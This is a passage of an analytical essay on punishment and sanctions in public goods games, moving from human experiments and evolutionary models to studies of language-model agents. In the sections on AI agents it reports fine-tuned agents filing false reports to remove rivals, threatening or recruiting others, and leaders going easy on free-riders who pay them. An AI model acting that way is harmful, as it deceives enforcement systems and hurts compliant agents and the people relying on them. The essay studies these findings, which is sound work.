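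The most surprising result is that the strength of punishment, meaning how much a target lost for each coin the punisher spent, had almost no influence on the predictions, less than any other feature. This ratio is central to deterrence theory. In the six-player game, for example, reducing it from three to one would let a lone free-rider keep a profit even if all five others spent a token each on punishing it. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that either the surroundings matter more than the design of the punishment, or their model picked up quirks of the first wave instead of a real pattern. People's responses to punishment may also depend on more than the money they lose, which would make the ratio less important for them than for an agent that calculates its payoff. If the result is right, severity may be one of the less important parts of a punishment rule.

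### How well can anyone predict it?

The researchers gave the same prediction task to 53 academics and 500 members of the public. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the first wave's average, the best model scored 0.53. The average of the academics' forecasts scored 0.02, and the average of the public's scored 0.05. None of the 553 individuals beat the model.

The academics' loss to the model is a little less striking than it looks. Only six of them were directly invited as researchers who had published on public goods games, and the rest came from a general pool of social scientists. The model had learned from 320 conditions run on the same software with similar participants, while the academics had to rely on published experiments that all differed from one another. With only 20 new pairs of conditions, the margin of error on the gap between the model and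 the academics just about includes zero. The task was also to forecast how much a group would earn with punishment, given what it earned without it, which is easier than forecasting the effect of punishment by itself.

The comparison still shows that general knowledge about punishment helps little with a particular case. According to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), there are more than 2,500 papers on punishment in these games. Someone who had read them all might know that chat, length and visibility matter but still be unable to predict whether punishment would help a particular group of six players. An operator who looks at a discovered punishment rule and judges it sensible is making the same sort of prediction.

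### A rule tuned in one setting

The search that produced the punishment rule used only one setting, a 40-round game in which players could send messages. Among people, a long game with communication is about the most favourable setting for punishment. If language-model agents are similar, the rule's good score is partly due to the setting, and the same rule could lower earnings among agents that meet briefly and can't talk.

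The later test with lower multipliers changed one feature and held the rest fixed, so it can't reveal interactions. In Alsobay and colleagues' data, for example, longer games seemed to help in groups with a chat but hardly mattered in groups without one, which a test on only one kind of group would have missed.

Testing every combination is not feasible, since 14 features with just two values each would give 16,384 of them. A more practical approach, which Alsobay and colleagues took, is to sample a few hundred settings across the whole range, fit a model, and check its predictions in settings that weren't used to fit it. With simulated agents, this takes computing time instead of 7,100 volunteers. It would also show where a rule stops working, which a high average score can hide.

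Such a model would be reliable only for settings and agents like those in the sample. Alsobay and colleagues kept the population the same throughout, and other researchers have found large differences between populations, including in how often people punish those who contribute. Abdullah Almaatouq, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that a policymaker who wants to know how an intervention will play out in a particular setting should run this kind of experiment there. The same advice applies to an operator, who would have to repeat the experiment after changing the model that runs the agents.

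## What happens when punishment is turned on those who cooperate?

Under the evolved rule, agents are supposed to punish free-riders, but the game lets players punish anyone. A player can spend a token to take three from the most generous member of the group. People sometimes do this, and in some places they do it often enough to cancel any increase in cooperation that punishment produces.

### The same game in sixteen cities

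In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities play the same public goods game. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. When punishment was allowed, a player could spend up to ten tokens on each of the others, and each token spent took three from its target. Players saw what everyone had contributed but never learned who had punished them.

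The researchers count punishment as antisocial if the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. The table lists the cities from most to least antisocial punishment, with average contributions out of 20.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
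| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |

Students in Boston contributed slightly less than students in Muscat when punishment was unavailable, and almost twice as much when it was available. Contributions rose with punishment in 13 cities, but in two of those the rise was too small to pass even a lenient statistical test. They fell slightly in the three cities with the most antisocial punishment. Groups there must have ended up poorer than without punishment, because they contributed less and each token spent on punishing destroyed three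 more.

The cities differed only a little in how harshly students punished free-riders, but a lot in how they treated contributors. In some cities, students punished contributors as harshly as free-riders. Under Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's condition, even a huge penalty deters nobody from free-riding if contributors are as likely to suffer it. Consistent with this, low contributors in cities with more antisocial punishment raised their contributions less after being punished.

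Low cooperation may partly cause antisocial punishment as well as result from it. In cities where students contributed less in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been punished, they later spent more on punishing contributors.

### Revenge, rivalry and standing out

Revenge is the obvious motive for punishing contributors. A free-rider who loses tokens can't see who took them but can guess that it was a high contributor. Across all 16 cities combined, people who received more punishment in one round punished contributors more in the next, but when each city was analysed separately, the link was clear in only seven.

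Revenge can't explain why people punish cooperators in the first round, because nobody has been punished yet. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, reanalysed that round separately and found that in five cities (Riyadh, Dnipropetrovsk, Minsk, Samara and Muscat), students were about equally likely to punish someone who had contributed less than they had and someone who had contributed the same or more.

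*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021), a second reanalysis, adds an experiment with 192 students in Haifa. It compares groups that stayed together with groups whose members never met twice. People spent about the same amount on punishing contributors in both, though they should have spent less among strangers if their motive was revenge. The punishment a person received in one round also didn't predict how much they punished contributors in the next.

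Many of the people who punished high contributors also punished low ones. In Boston, 45 per cent of participants punished only those who contributed less than they did, and 10 per cent punished both lower and higher contributors. In Athens the figures were 10 and 55 per cent. The reanalysis calls people who punished both "norm-keepers". They typically contributed about half their tokens, and they seem to have been trying to make others contribute a middling amount too.

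Herrmann and colleagues had suggested conformity as one motive among several. Some people may resent a generous player for making them look bad, and some may punish a contributor in the hope of getting still more. Others may want to finish ahead. A punisher gives up one token and the target loses three, so each token spent moves the punisher two tokens up relative to the target. Wanting to finish ahead requires no grievance or norm, so it is the easiest of these motives to imagine in a program that pursues a goal.

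Retaliation becomes easier when players know who punished them. Nikiforakis tested this in a 2008 public goods experiment in which players could retaliate after the first stage of punishment. Topaz (2026) writes in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* that such counter-punishment makes cooperators less willing to punish free-riders, and that cooperation breaks down.

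The payoffs in the six-player game show why cooperators might hold back from punishing. Suppose all five contributors spend a token each to punish a lone free-rider, which then spends its maximum of three tokens punishing three of them, one token on each. Those three have now lost four tokens each instead of one, and the punishers' average loss has risen from 1 token to 2.8. The free-rider gains nothing immediately, but if it scares off three of its five punishers, free-riding becomes profitable again.

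### How much of this is culture?

Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging less strongly. It was also harsher where the rule of law was weaker, as measured by an index covering courts, police and the enforcement of contracts.

In a commentary, the economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, noting that six of the countries with the least rank high on civil liberties, political rights and press freedom. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China doesn't fit, since it scores poorly on all of these and the students in Chengdu rarely punished contributors. With only 15 countries, most of them represented by a single pool of students, it is very hard to separate the rule of law from income or anything else that varies with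 it.

A later experiment, also involving Gächter, did not find this pattern. In *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (2021), Weber, Beranek and colleagues had students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey play a single round with punishment. They predicted more antisocial punishment in Morocco and Turkey than in the other two countries but found slightly less.

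Even so, the option to punish raised contributions only in the United States (from 7.1 to 8.1 tokens out of 20) and Britain (from 7.9 to 10.4). The main difference was that American and British students expected others to contribute more and were more likely to expect punishment for free-riding. So punishment can fail to help a group whose members don't expect it to work, even if they don't punish contributors unusually often.

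This result doesn't overturn the earlier one, because a single round can't show what builds up over ten, and each punishment token in this experiment took only two from its target. Weber and colleagues also note that earlier single-round experiments found antisocial punishment in Russia and almost none in Switzerland. Populations do seem to differ, but a country's institutions don't reliably predict what a particular group will do.

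### What the early models left out

In many evolutionary models, the modellers allowed only cooperators to punish, and only defectors to be punished, so this problem could not arise. In 2010, David Rand and three colleagues dropped that restriction in a model of players on a grid and found that antisocial punishment can stop cooperation and punishment from evolving together.

Rand and Nowak then did the same for the kind of game in which Hauert and colleagues had found that punishment could evolve, where players may stay out and receive a fixed income. A player can cooperate, defect or stay out as a "loner", and can punish or spare each of these three types, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies. The earlier models had allowed four. They calculated how common each strategy would be in the long run for 100,000 random combinations of payoffs, and the averages were as follows.

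| Who may punish | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| Only cooperators, and only defectors as targets | 87% | 6% | 8% |
| Anyone, with anyone as a target | 34% | 30% | 37% |

Punishment appears to strongly aid cooperation, but the benefit disappears once everyone can punish. With all 24 strategies included, cooperators were in the minority for more than 98 per cent of the payoff combinations.

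The reason is the cycle that these optional games produce, in which defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors and cooperators replace loners. If only cooperators can punish, they stop the cycle by fending off defectors. But if loners can also punish, they can fend off cooperators.

In one of Rand and Nowak's examples, groups have five members, a contribution of 1 triples in value, and a loner receives a fixed payoff of 1. In a group of two cooperators and three loners, each cooperator contributes 1 and gets 3 back. This net gain of 2 is twice a loner's payoff, so cooperation spreads. But if each loner gives up 0.3 per target to reduce every cooperator's payoff by 1, each cooperator ends with −1 and each loner with 0.4. The loners have less than they would have had without punishing, but more than the cooperators, and in this model strategies that do better than their rivals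 spread.

Defectors likewise protected themselves by punishing loners. Loners carried out about four-fifths of the punishment of cooperators. Cooperation did well only when contributions multiplied greatly and punishment was almost harmless. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment mostly defends whatever a player already does, and that everyone would gain if all sides gave it up.

Rand and Nowak looked online for loners who punish contributors. They let 196 participants choose between a public goods game and a fixed payment, then had everyone play a second game with punishment. The quarter who had taken the fixed payment spent about twice as much as the others on punishing people who contributed at least as much as they did. This fits the model, although the researchers accept that other explanations are possible. In an agent society, a similar loner could be an agent that has withdrawn from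 a shared project but can still file complaints against its members.

The model also doesn't match how people behave in games that nobody can leave. When every kind of punishment was allowed in these games, defectors who punish cooperators always won in the model, but real people often cooperate. Rand and Nowak's explanation is that people bring habits from situations where they could stay out.

### Two ways back to cooperation

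*Leaving the loners alone* (García and Traulsen, 2012) showed that evolution favours cooperation again if loners can't punish, even when defectors can still punish cooperators. Barring loners from punishing seems the more natural assumption when staying out means having no contact with the group. The result also qualifies the earlier point that freedom to leave protects agents from bad rules. That freedom protects the agents who leave, but those who stay are at risk if the leavers can still punish them.

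García and Traulsen (2019) later studied players who can coordinate their punishment, again with every strategy available, in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*. They found that coordinated punishment of free-riders can emerge but doesn't last reliably, partly because players can also coordinate against cooperators. Boyd and colleagues' model, in which coordination let punishers spread from small numbers, didn't include players who coordinate against cooperators.

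In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) found a stranger way for punishment to support cooperation again. In their model, players on a large grid play only with their neighbours, in groups of five. There are four types: cooperators who never punish, defectors who never punish, cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish cooperators. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more.

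If contributions multiply by 3.8, cooperators survive by clustering together, and antisocial punishment hardly matters. If they multiply by only 3, cooperators need punishment to survive. At this lower multiplier, cooperation always dies out when the grid holds only punishing cooperators and punishing defectors. But when cooperators and defectors who don't punish are also present, punishing cooperators can take over completely.

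Cooperators who punish can survive antisocial punishment because some defectors don't punish. These plain defectors leave antisocial punishment to others and avoid the loss of payoff it brings, so they do better next to cooperators than punishing defectors do. They therefore form a thin layer around a cluster of punishing cooperators and keep the more dangerous punishing defectors away from it. The cooperators can beat plain defectors, so the cluster expands. In one simulation with 640,000 players, cooperators nearly died out before a small cluster recovered and filled the whole grid.

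This requires that punishers lose a fairly large amount compared with the damage they do, but not so much that cooperators can't bear the loss. It also requires a large population with stable neighbours. When anyone can meet anyone, cooperators die out unless contributions are multiplied by more than the group size. The result might apply to thousands of agents that each deal with a few fixed partners, but not to six agents that all play together, because they have no neighbourhoods in which a protective layer could form.

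### What a rule search leaves out

The difference between 87 and 34 per cent cooperation came entirely from which uses of punishment the modellers allowed. A rule search can be restricted in the same way even if its software lets any player punish any other. In the public goods search, every agent read the same rule, which named free-riders as the targets. As long as the agents obey it, the search tests only the restricted case, in which cooperators punish defectors.

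We therefore can't tell from the score how the rule would do among agents that punish contributors, retaliate against punishers or report them falsely. The closest test is the arms race with hostile free-riders, in which the cooperators' score fell sharply. But those free-riders started with rules against contributing as well as rules for punishing cooperators, so antisocial punishment may account for only part of the drop.

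A search meant to test whether punishment helps has to include some agents that misuse it. Otherwise the designers have partly decided the answer by choosing the population.

### When the poorest player is removed

The public goods game used in that search also gives agents a reason to misuse punishment, because the Overseer periodically removes the poorest player. Suppose all six players start with equal wealth. Five contribute, including A and B, and one free-rides. The Overseer is about to remove someone.

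| What players do | A | B | Other three contributors | Free-rider | Who is poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | five contributors, tied |
| Only A punishes, and targets the free-rider | 11.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 19.5 | A |
| Only A punishes, and targets B | 11.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | B |
| All five contributors punish the free-rider | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 | free-rider |

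If nobody punishes, A has a one-in-five chance of removal (assuming the Overseer breaks ties at random). If A follows the evolved rule and the others don't, A is certain to be removed. Spending the same token on B instead makes A safe, even though B has contributed everything. Contributors are the best targets because they are close to the bottom. The free-rider is ten tokens ahead, and each token A spends closes the gap by only two, so even A's maximum of three wouldn't close it.

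B can make the same calculation. If every player spends one token to punish a neighbour, so that each is punished once, everyone loses four tokens, the group loses 24 in total, and the ranking stays the same. Something like this may have happened in the groups that played without rules.

When each of the five contributors spends one token on punishment, the threat deters a lone free-rider only if each token spent destroys more than 1.5 of the free-rider's tokens. But a player can improve their rank by attacking an equally rich contributor whenever each token spent destroys more than one, so any exchange rate high enough to make the one-token rule work also makes it worthwhile to attack a contributor.

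A designer could lower the rate so that each token spent on punishment removes only one from the target, and have everyone spend three tokens on a free-rider, which would still take 15 from it. A lone attacker would then lose as much as its target, though two attackers together would still each lose less than the target. It would be simpler to have the Overseer remove whoever has contributed least, since punishment can't change what a player has already contributed.

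## How do AI agents behave under sanctions and surveillance?

Researchers can easily test a penalty on agents that might misuse it by training or instructing some of them to behave badly. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) did this with half of each simulated group and let every agent report any other for breaking the rules. Agents gave up nothing by filing a report, and a report could lead the system to remove its target permanently.

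### False reports against rivals

The agents competed in three settings. Between 16 and 64 advertisers wrote posts for different products, and 64 simulated users each voted for a favourite. Chatbot services competed in pairs to give the better answer to a user's request. Between 4 and 20 commercial fishers shared a lake whose fish stock regrows unless they take too much. Each setting had written rules adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive claims in advertisements. Each game lasted 15 rounds.

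Ye and Steinhardt made their bad agents in two ways. The first was to fine-tune (further train) the open model Qwen3-Next-80B on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which came from the three settings. The good agents received the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. The second way was to write instructions, which ranged from winning at all costs to explicitly using reports against competitors.

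In the first version of the system, any report removed its target immediately. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones, although they had instructions to comply. In the advertising and chatbot settings, they also filed a much larger share of false reports, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Some of these agents wrote in their reasoning that reporting a seller of a similar product would eliminate a competitor, though nobody had trained them to misuse reports. A few threatened other agents or tried to recruit them to file reports.

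The chatbot instructions came close to suggesting false reports. In one sentence, they told every agent to think about improving its position on the leaderboard and about whether its last opponent deserved a report. But the good agents read the same instructions and rarely filed false reports.

In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain that an advertiser gains from any rival's removal, while a fisher gains most from the removal of one that overfishes. It may also have helped that everyone could see each fisher's catch, which made a fair accusation easy to find. But agents with aggressive instructions still filed so many false reports that most of the fishers were gone within three rounds.

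Ye and Steinhardt repeated the test with GPT-OSS-120B, the model used for the agents in the public goods search. After the same fine-tuning on bad advice and insecure code, it too filed mostly false reports in the advertising and chatbot settings. So the agents' obedience in that search can't be used to predict how agents built on the same model would behave if something had gone wrong in their training.

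Some of the "false" reports were probably justified. A report counted as false if another model, GPT-5-mini, found no violation by the target. A more expensive judge reviewed a sample of transcripts and found violations by 13 per cent of the advertisers that GPT-5-mini had cleared, 28 per cent of the chatbots and 37 per cent of the fishers. The published figures therefore overstate how many innocent agents the system removed, especially in fishing.

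### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the first version, which they call Naive, with four alternatives.

| Mechanism | When it removes the accused | What a rejected report does to the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | After any report | Nothing, since it accepts every report |
| Checked | If a small language model confirms the violation | Nothing |
| Backfire | If the small model confirms the violation | Removes the reporter |
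| RepVote | If reporters with enough combined reputation accuse it and the small model confirms | Lowers the reporter's reputation |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote | Lowers the reporter's reputation, by more each time |

Under EscRepVote, an agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones has

*reputation = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f)).*

Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. An agent that files only false reports drops to 1/3 after the first, 1/6 after the second and 2/21 after the third. The system checks an accused agent once the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to 2/3. One report from a newcomer is enough, but it takes two reports from agents that have filed one false report, four from agents that have filed two, and seven from agents that have filed three.

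RepVote replaces the last term in the formula with *f*, so the same agent would drop only to 1/2, 2/5 and 1/3. Two confirmed reports then offset each false one, so an agent could keep its starting reputation indefinitely even if a third of its reports were false, or 100 out of 300. With escalation, it could make at most nine false reports out of 300, because offsetting the first takes six confirmed reports and offsetting the first two takes 18.

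The formula treats honest mistakes the same way. Ye and Steinhardt check reports with Qwen3-0.6B, which they chose because it takes little compute to run, and a model that small will sometimes reject a fair report. An honest reporter then loses half its influence but stays in the group, whereas Backfire would have removed it.

### Who still loses a place wrongly

The researchers tested the five mechanisms in 12 settings, combining the three environments with four kinds of bad agent (one fine-tuned and three instructed). Their score compares how fast a mechanism removes agents that broke the rules with how fast it removes agents that didn't. A mechanism that scores 1 does no better than removing agents at random, and one that scores 2 removes rule-breakers roughly twice as fast as other agents.

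EscRepVote came first in four settings, second in seven and third in one, where it was almost level with the top two. Backfire won five settings, all with agents whose instructions encouraged false reports. Such agents report so often that they soon get themselves removed. But against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot setting, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than random. Checked won two settings and RepVote won one. Naive won none and scored below 1 in five settings.

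Small differences between these scores mean little, because EscRepVote scored 2.76 against fine-tuned advertisers in the main comparison, with eight random seeds, and 3.40 in a separate test of the same setting, with four. The broader pattern is more believable. An operator who knows that agents will flood the system with false reports might choose Backfire, while one who doesn't know what to expect would be safer with EscRepVote, which never scored below 1.77.

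A system that scores 1.77 still removes about 20 per cent of the compliant agents by the time it has removed 35 per cent of the rule-breakers. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism halves the rate of wrongful removals compared with Naive, while catching rule-breakers at the same rate. EscRepVote removes an agent only if the small model confirms the violation, so the remaining errors come from that model (or from the judge that labels agents as compliant). A better model for confirming violations would probably help more than a better reputation formula.

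Every removal in these simulations was permanent. Ye and Steinhardt suggest temporary suspension or reduced visibility as alternatives but didn't test them, so nobody knows whether brief exclusions would work as well here as they did for the planner in Koster and colleagues' fund game. The study measured which agents the system removed, but not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better.

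### The same power in different models

Agents running on different models use a power to punish very differently. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the software pairs the agents at random, and one agent in each pair can give units to the other, who receives twice as many. No two agents meet twice, so a generous agent benefits only if others treat it better as a result. To make this possible, donors see how much the recipient gave last time and how much the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that.

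After each game, the richer half of the group survives. New agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the process runs for ten generations. In a second version, donors can also spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Average resources when punishment was available |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Rose |
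| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Changed little |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Fell sharply |

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude's agents used punishment to reach higher scores. But the agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of around 7,200 encounters across the five runs, or about four times. If the option helped, it must have done so mainly as a threat, which is possible because every agent's instructions included a warning that others might punish it. The higher scores could also have been due to luck. In the version without punishment, cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs, the two whose first generation happened to be least generous. More generous first generations would have raised that version's average.

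Gemini's agents may have punished others to improve their own rank, since only the richer half survived. Players in the public goods game could similarly escape the Overseer by making someone else poorer. We can't tell from the punishment rates alone whether the agents that Gemini's agents punished had been ungenerous.

Evidence on how harsh a penalty needs to be comes mostly from simpler programs. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten agents that harvest a shared resource, inspect one another and may punish anyone who takes more than the group's limit. At first the agents followed fixed formulas and copied successful neighbours. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation quickly collapsed. When the resource regrew at a moderate rate, stronger penalties generally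 kept groups alive longer, though the benefit didn't increase steadily.

Gupta and colleagues then replaced the formulas with seven language models. They didn't vary or remove punishment for these agents, so their earlier results on the strength of punishment may not apply to language models. When the resource regrew fast, the choice of model explained 28 per cent of the variation in how long groups survived, while the share of agents that started with altruistic instructions explained 2 per cent. Groups running on DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while those running on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. Some groups of smaller models starved because they harvested too little, which penalties for taking too much can't prevent.

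*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) varies the penalty for language-model agents. When a punisher gave up 1 unit to take 6 from its target, agents that cooperated and punished took over the population, as Boyd and Richerson's theory predicts. But each agent had a written strategy, and the model always followed it when choosing whether to cooperate or defect. The result therefore shows that a language model can act out the theory, but it is little evidence of how one would respond to a penalty without a written strategy.

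### When everyone can watch the enforcer

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 public goods games with two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In each group of five, one agent led for all 15 rounds and could see what everyone contributed and fine the other members. Some leaders were told to maximise only their own payoff, some to raise the group's earnings as well, and some to put the group first if the two conflicted. In some games, members could also pay the leader privately.

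The two models had different weaknesses. Luna's leaders fined free-riders much less when the free-riders offered them payments, even under instructions to put the group first. Haiku's members rarely offered payments, but its leaders often fined too heavily for the group's good. Before payments were possible, Haiku groups earned 83 points a round when the leader cared only about its own payoff and 66 when the leader put the group first. Groups would average 50 points if nobody contributed and the leader fined nobody, and 125 if everyone contributed everything. Telling an enforcer to serve the group evidently didn't guarantee that the group would benefit. The study had no games without fines, so it can't show whether these groups would have been better off with no enforcer.

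Baltaji and Varshney then gave all members a record of past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and fines. They tested two models under three sets of instructions, which gave six comparisons. Disclosure lowered group earnings by 7 per cent in one, raised them by 9 per cent in another and made no significant difference in the other four. Offers to Luna's leaders became three to four times larger once the whole group could see them.

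Disclosure did more harm when the researchers planted an agent that never contributed and regularly offered the leader a small payment. Group earnings were lower with disclosure in all six comparisons, and significantly lower in five, by 4.5 to 15 per cent. Luna's members could see that a free-rider was escaping punishment, and under two of the three sets of instructions they roughly halved their own contributions. Haiku's members didn't start paying the leader, but many also contributed less after seeing an agent free-ride, even when the leader had fined it. Baltaji and Varshney also mention members using coercive tactics against leaders.

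The members could watch the leader but couldn't replace it or overturn its decisions. That may be why disclosure did so little good, since they could only use the information to change their own contributions and payments. Members also saw everything in the record at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a free-rider from that of seeing a lenient leader. It also doesn't test whether leaders need to watch members so closely, because leaders could see every contribution in every game.

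### Do findings about people carry over?

Some of these behaviors resemble those seen in people. Baltaji and Varshney adapted their game from a 2017 experiment with people by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, who also found that anti-corruption measures can backfire. The false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations resemble antisocial punishment among people, at least where the motive is to finish ahead.

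The best-known human result, that punishment raises contributions, is less reliable for language models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave small Qwen 2.5 models the game that Herrmann and colleagues used with students. Punishment raised the students' final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20 but didn't raise the models'. Some of the models punished high contributors from the first round, and there was no sign of the retaliation that occurs among people.

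One reason may be that the models had less to correct. Without punishment, people contribute less each round, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models also contributed as usual in the last round, when people tend to hold back. Teo argues that a model recalls how cooperative players should be in a certain type of game and stays at that level, instead of revising its view of the other players during play. If so, a penalty described in the instructions could have a large effect on an agent, while a penalty it suffers during play has almost none. Larger and newer models may behave differently. But *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) also found that human deterrence carried over only in part, since the Grok agents in its simulated town kept offending after sanctions.

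A penalty can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent acts as though it has something to lose. *In Search of Machine Normativity* calls this a stake and traces it in animals to biological drives. A language model's stake can come from its instructions or from patterns of behaviour learned in training. An agent may therefore try to avoid losing tokens in one game because the prompt tells it to maximise them, but ignore an equally large loss in another game whose prompt emphasises something else.

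Programs that learn from their payoffs are closer than language-model agents to the agents in deterrence theory. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error to keep prices high and to start a temporary price war to punish any algorithm that undercut the others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which similar programs colluded less as the penalty for high prices grew, until they hardly colluded at all. The penalties were part of the calculation that updated each program's behaviour. The language-model agents in the experiments above don't learn in this way while they play. They read that they have lost something, and their response depends on the model and its instructions.

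Few studies have yet measured how current language models respond to harsher penalties. Baltaji and Varshney let some leaders impose three times as much in fines as others, but their main comparisons average over both groups.

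## Can cooperation be secured without punishment?

The public goods search never compared punishment with a contract, or with a mediator that makes moves on agents' behalf. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts and mediators, along with two ways of letting agents respond to what others did earlier.

Six models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game (one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns) and the traveler's dilemma (each of two sellers can gain by undercutting the other). The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They were told to maximise their own points.

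In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| What the researchers added | Average earnings | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with a record of their past play | 0.32 | not measured |
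| The same, plus the record of their past partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| A mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repeated play still relies on a kind of punishment, the threat to stop cooperating. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains one point in that round, but loses one in every later round if the partner responds by defecting for good. Each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so the defector could expect four more rounds and a loss of four points.

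Models didn't earn more when they could also see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. Their earnings were slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error.

### How a mediator and a contract change the game

A mediator in *CoopEval* is a published plan that makes the same move for every player who delegates to it, and the move depends on how many delegate. In the six-player public goods game, the plan could be to contribute everyone's 10 tokens if all six delegate, and otherwise to contribute nothing. If all six delegated, each would earn 15 tokens. If one stayed out, it would earn at most 10, because the mediator would contribute nothing for the other five. Agents would therefore have no incentive to stay out, even without a fine.

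This plan is fragile, since one faulty agent that never delegates brings everyone down to 10 tokens. But a plan that tolerates one agent not delegating gives agents an incentive to be that one. That agent would earn 22.5 tokens and the other five 12.5 each. None of the five would gain by also refusing to delegate, because the mediator would then stop contributing.

A contract attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if every player signs. In the six-player game, it could require anyone who contributes nothing to pay 8 tokens, split among the other five. A lone free-rider would then earn 14.5 tokens instead of the 15 it would get by contributing. The payment is the same however many agents hold back, so contributing always earns an agent half a token more, whereas the one-token punishment rule fails against two free-riders. Because the payment only moves tokens between players,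 the group earns 85 tokens in total with one free-rider, compared with 65 when five contributors punish.

Agents in *CoopEval* had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which one to use. Some agreed to bad terms. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that players earn if nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. Each match-up had three repetitions, so the margin of error on Claude's figure is very wide. Still, a contract can clearly move points between signatories as well as make them cooperate.

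Tewolde and colleagues didn't include costly punishment among their mechanisms, so their results show that self-interested models can cooperate without it, but not that contracts work better than punishment.

### Is a payment for breach coercive?

Once everyone has signed, a contract like this secures compliance by threatening a loss, just as a fine does. The difference is that the agent agreed to the contract, so the test should be whether the agent could have refused.

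In *CoopEval*, a single refusal cancels the contract, and the game goes ahead under its original rules. The invitation to sign is an offer because it gives each agent a new option and leaves those who refuse no worse off than if they had never been invited, and an agent comes under threat only if it accepts. The evolved punishment rule gave agents no such choice, and when agents voted on rules by majority, the outvoted agents were bound by them too.

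Consent means less if refusing brings a loss. Suppose five agents could sign a contract without the sixth and then cut the sixth off from trade. They would be threatening it with exclusion, even if the contract didn't mention this. A designer could also make the game without a contract so unrewarding that agents would sign almost anything. In *CoopEval*, the alternative to signing was poor because nearly everyone defected without a mechanism, but this was a result of the game itself, not of a loss someone had added to get signatures.

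A breach payment therefore seems acceptable as a non-coercive alternative if the agent knew the terms, could refuse without penalty, and isn't bound forever. An agent that later wants to break the contract is still under pressure, but it agreed to that pressure. Requiring every agent's signature protects refusers best, but it also gives each agent a veto, which is manageable among three agents and probably not among thousands.

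### Eight ways to run a market

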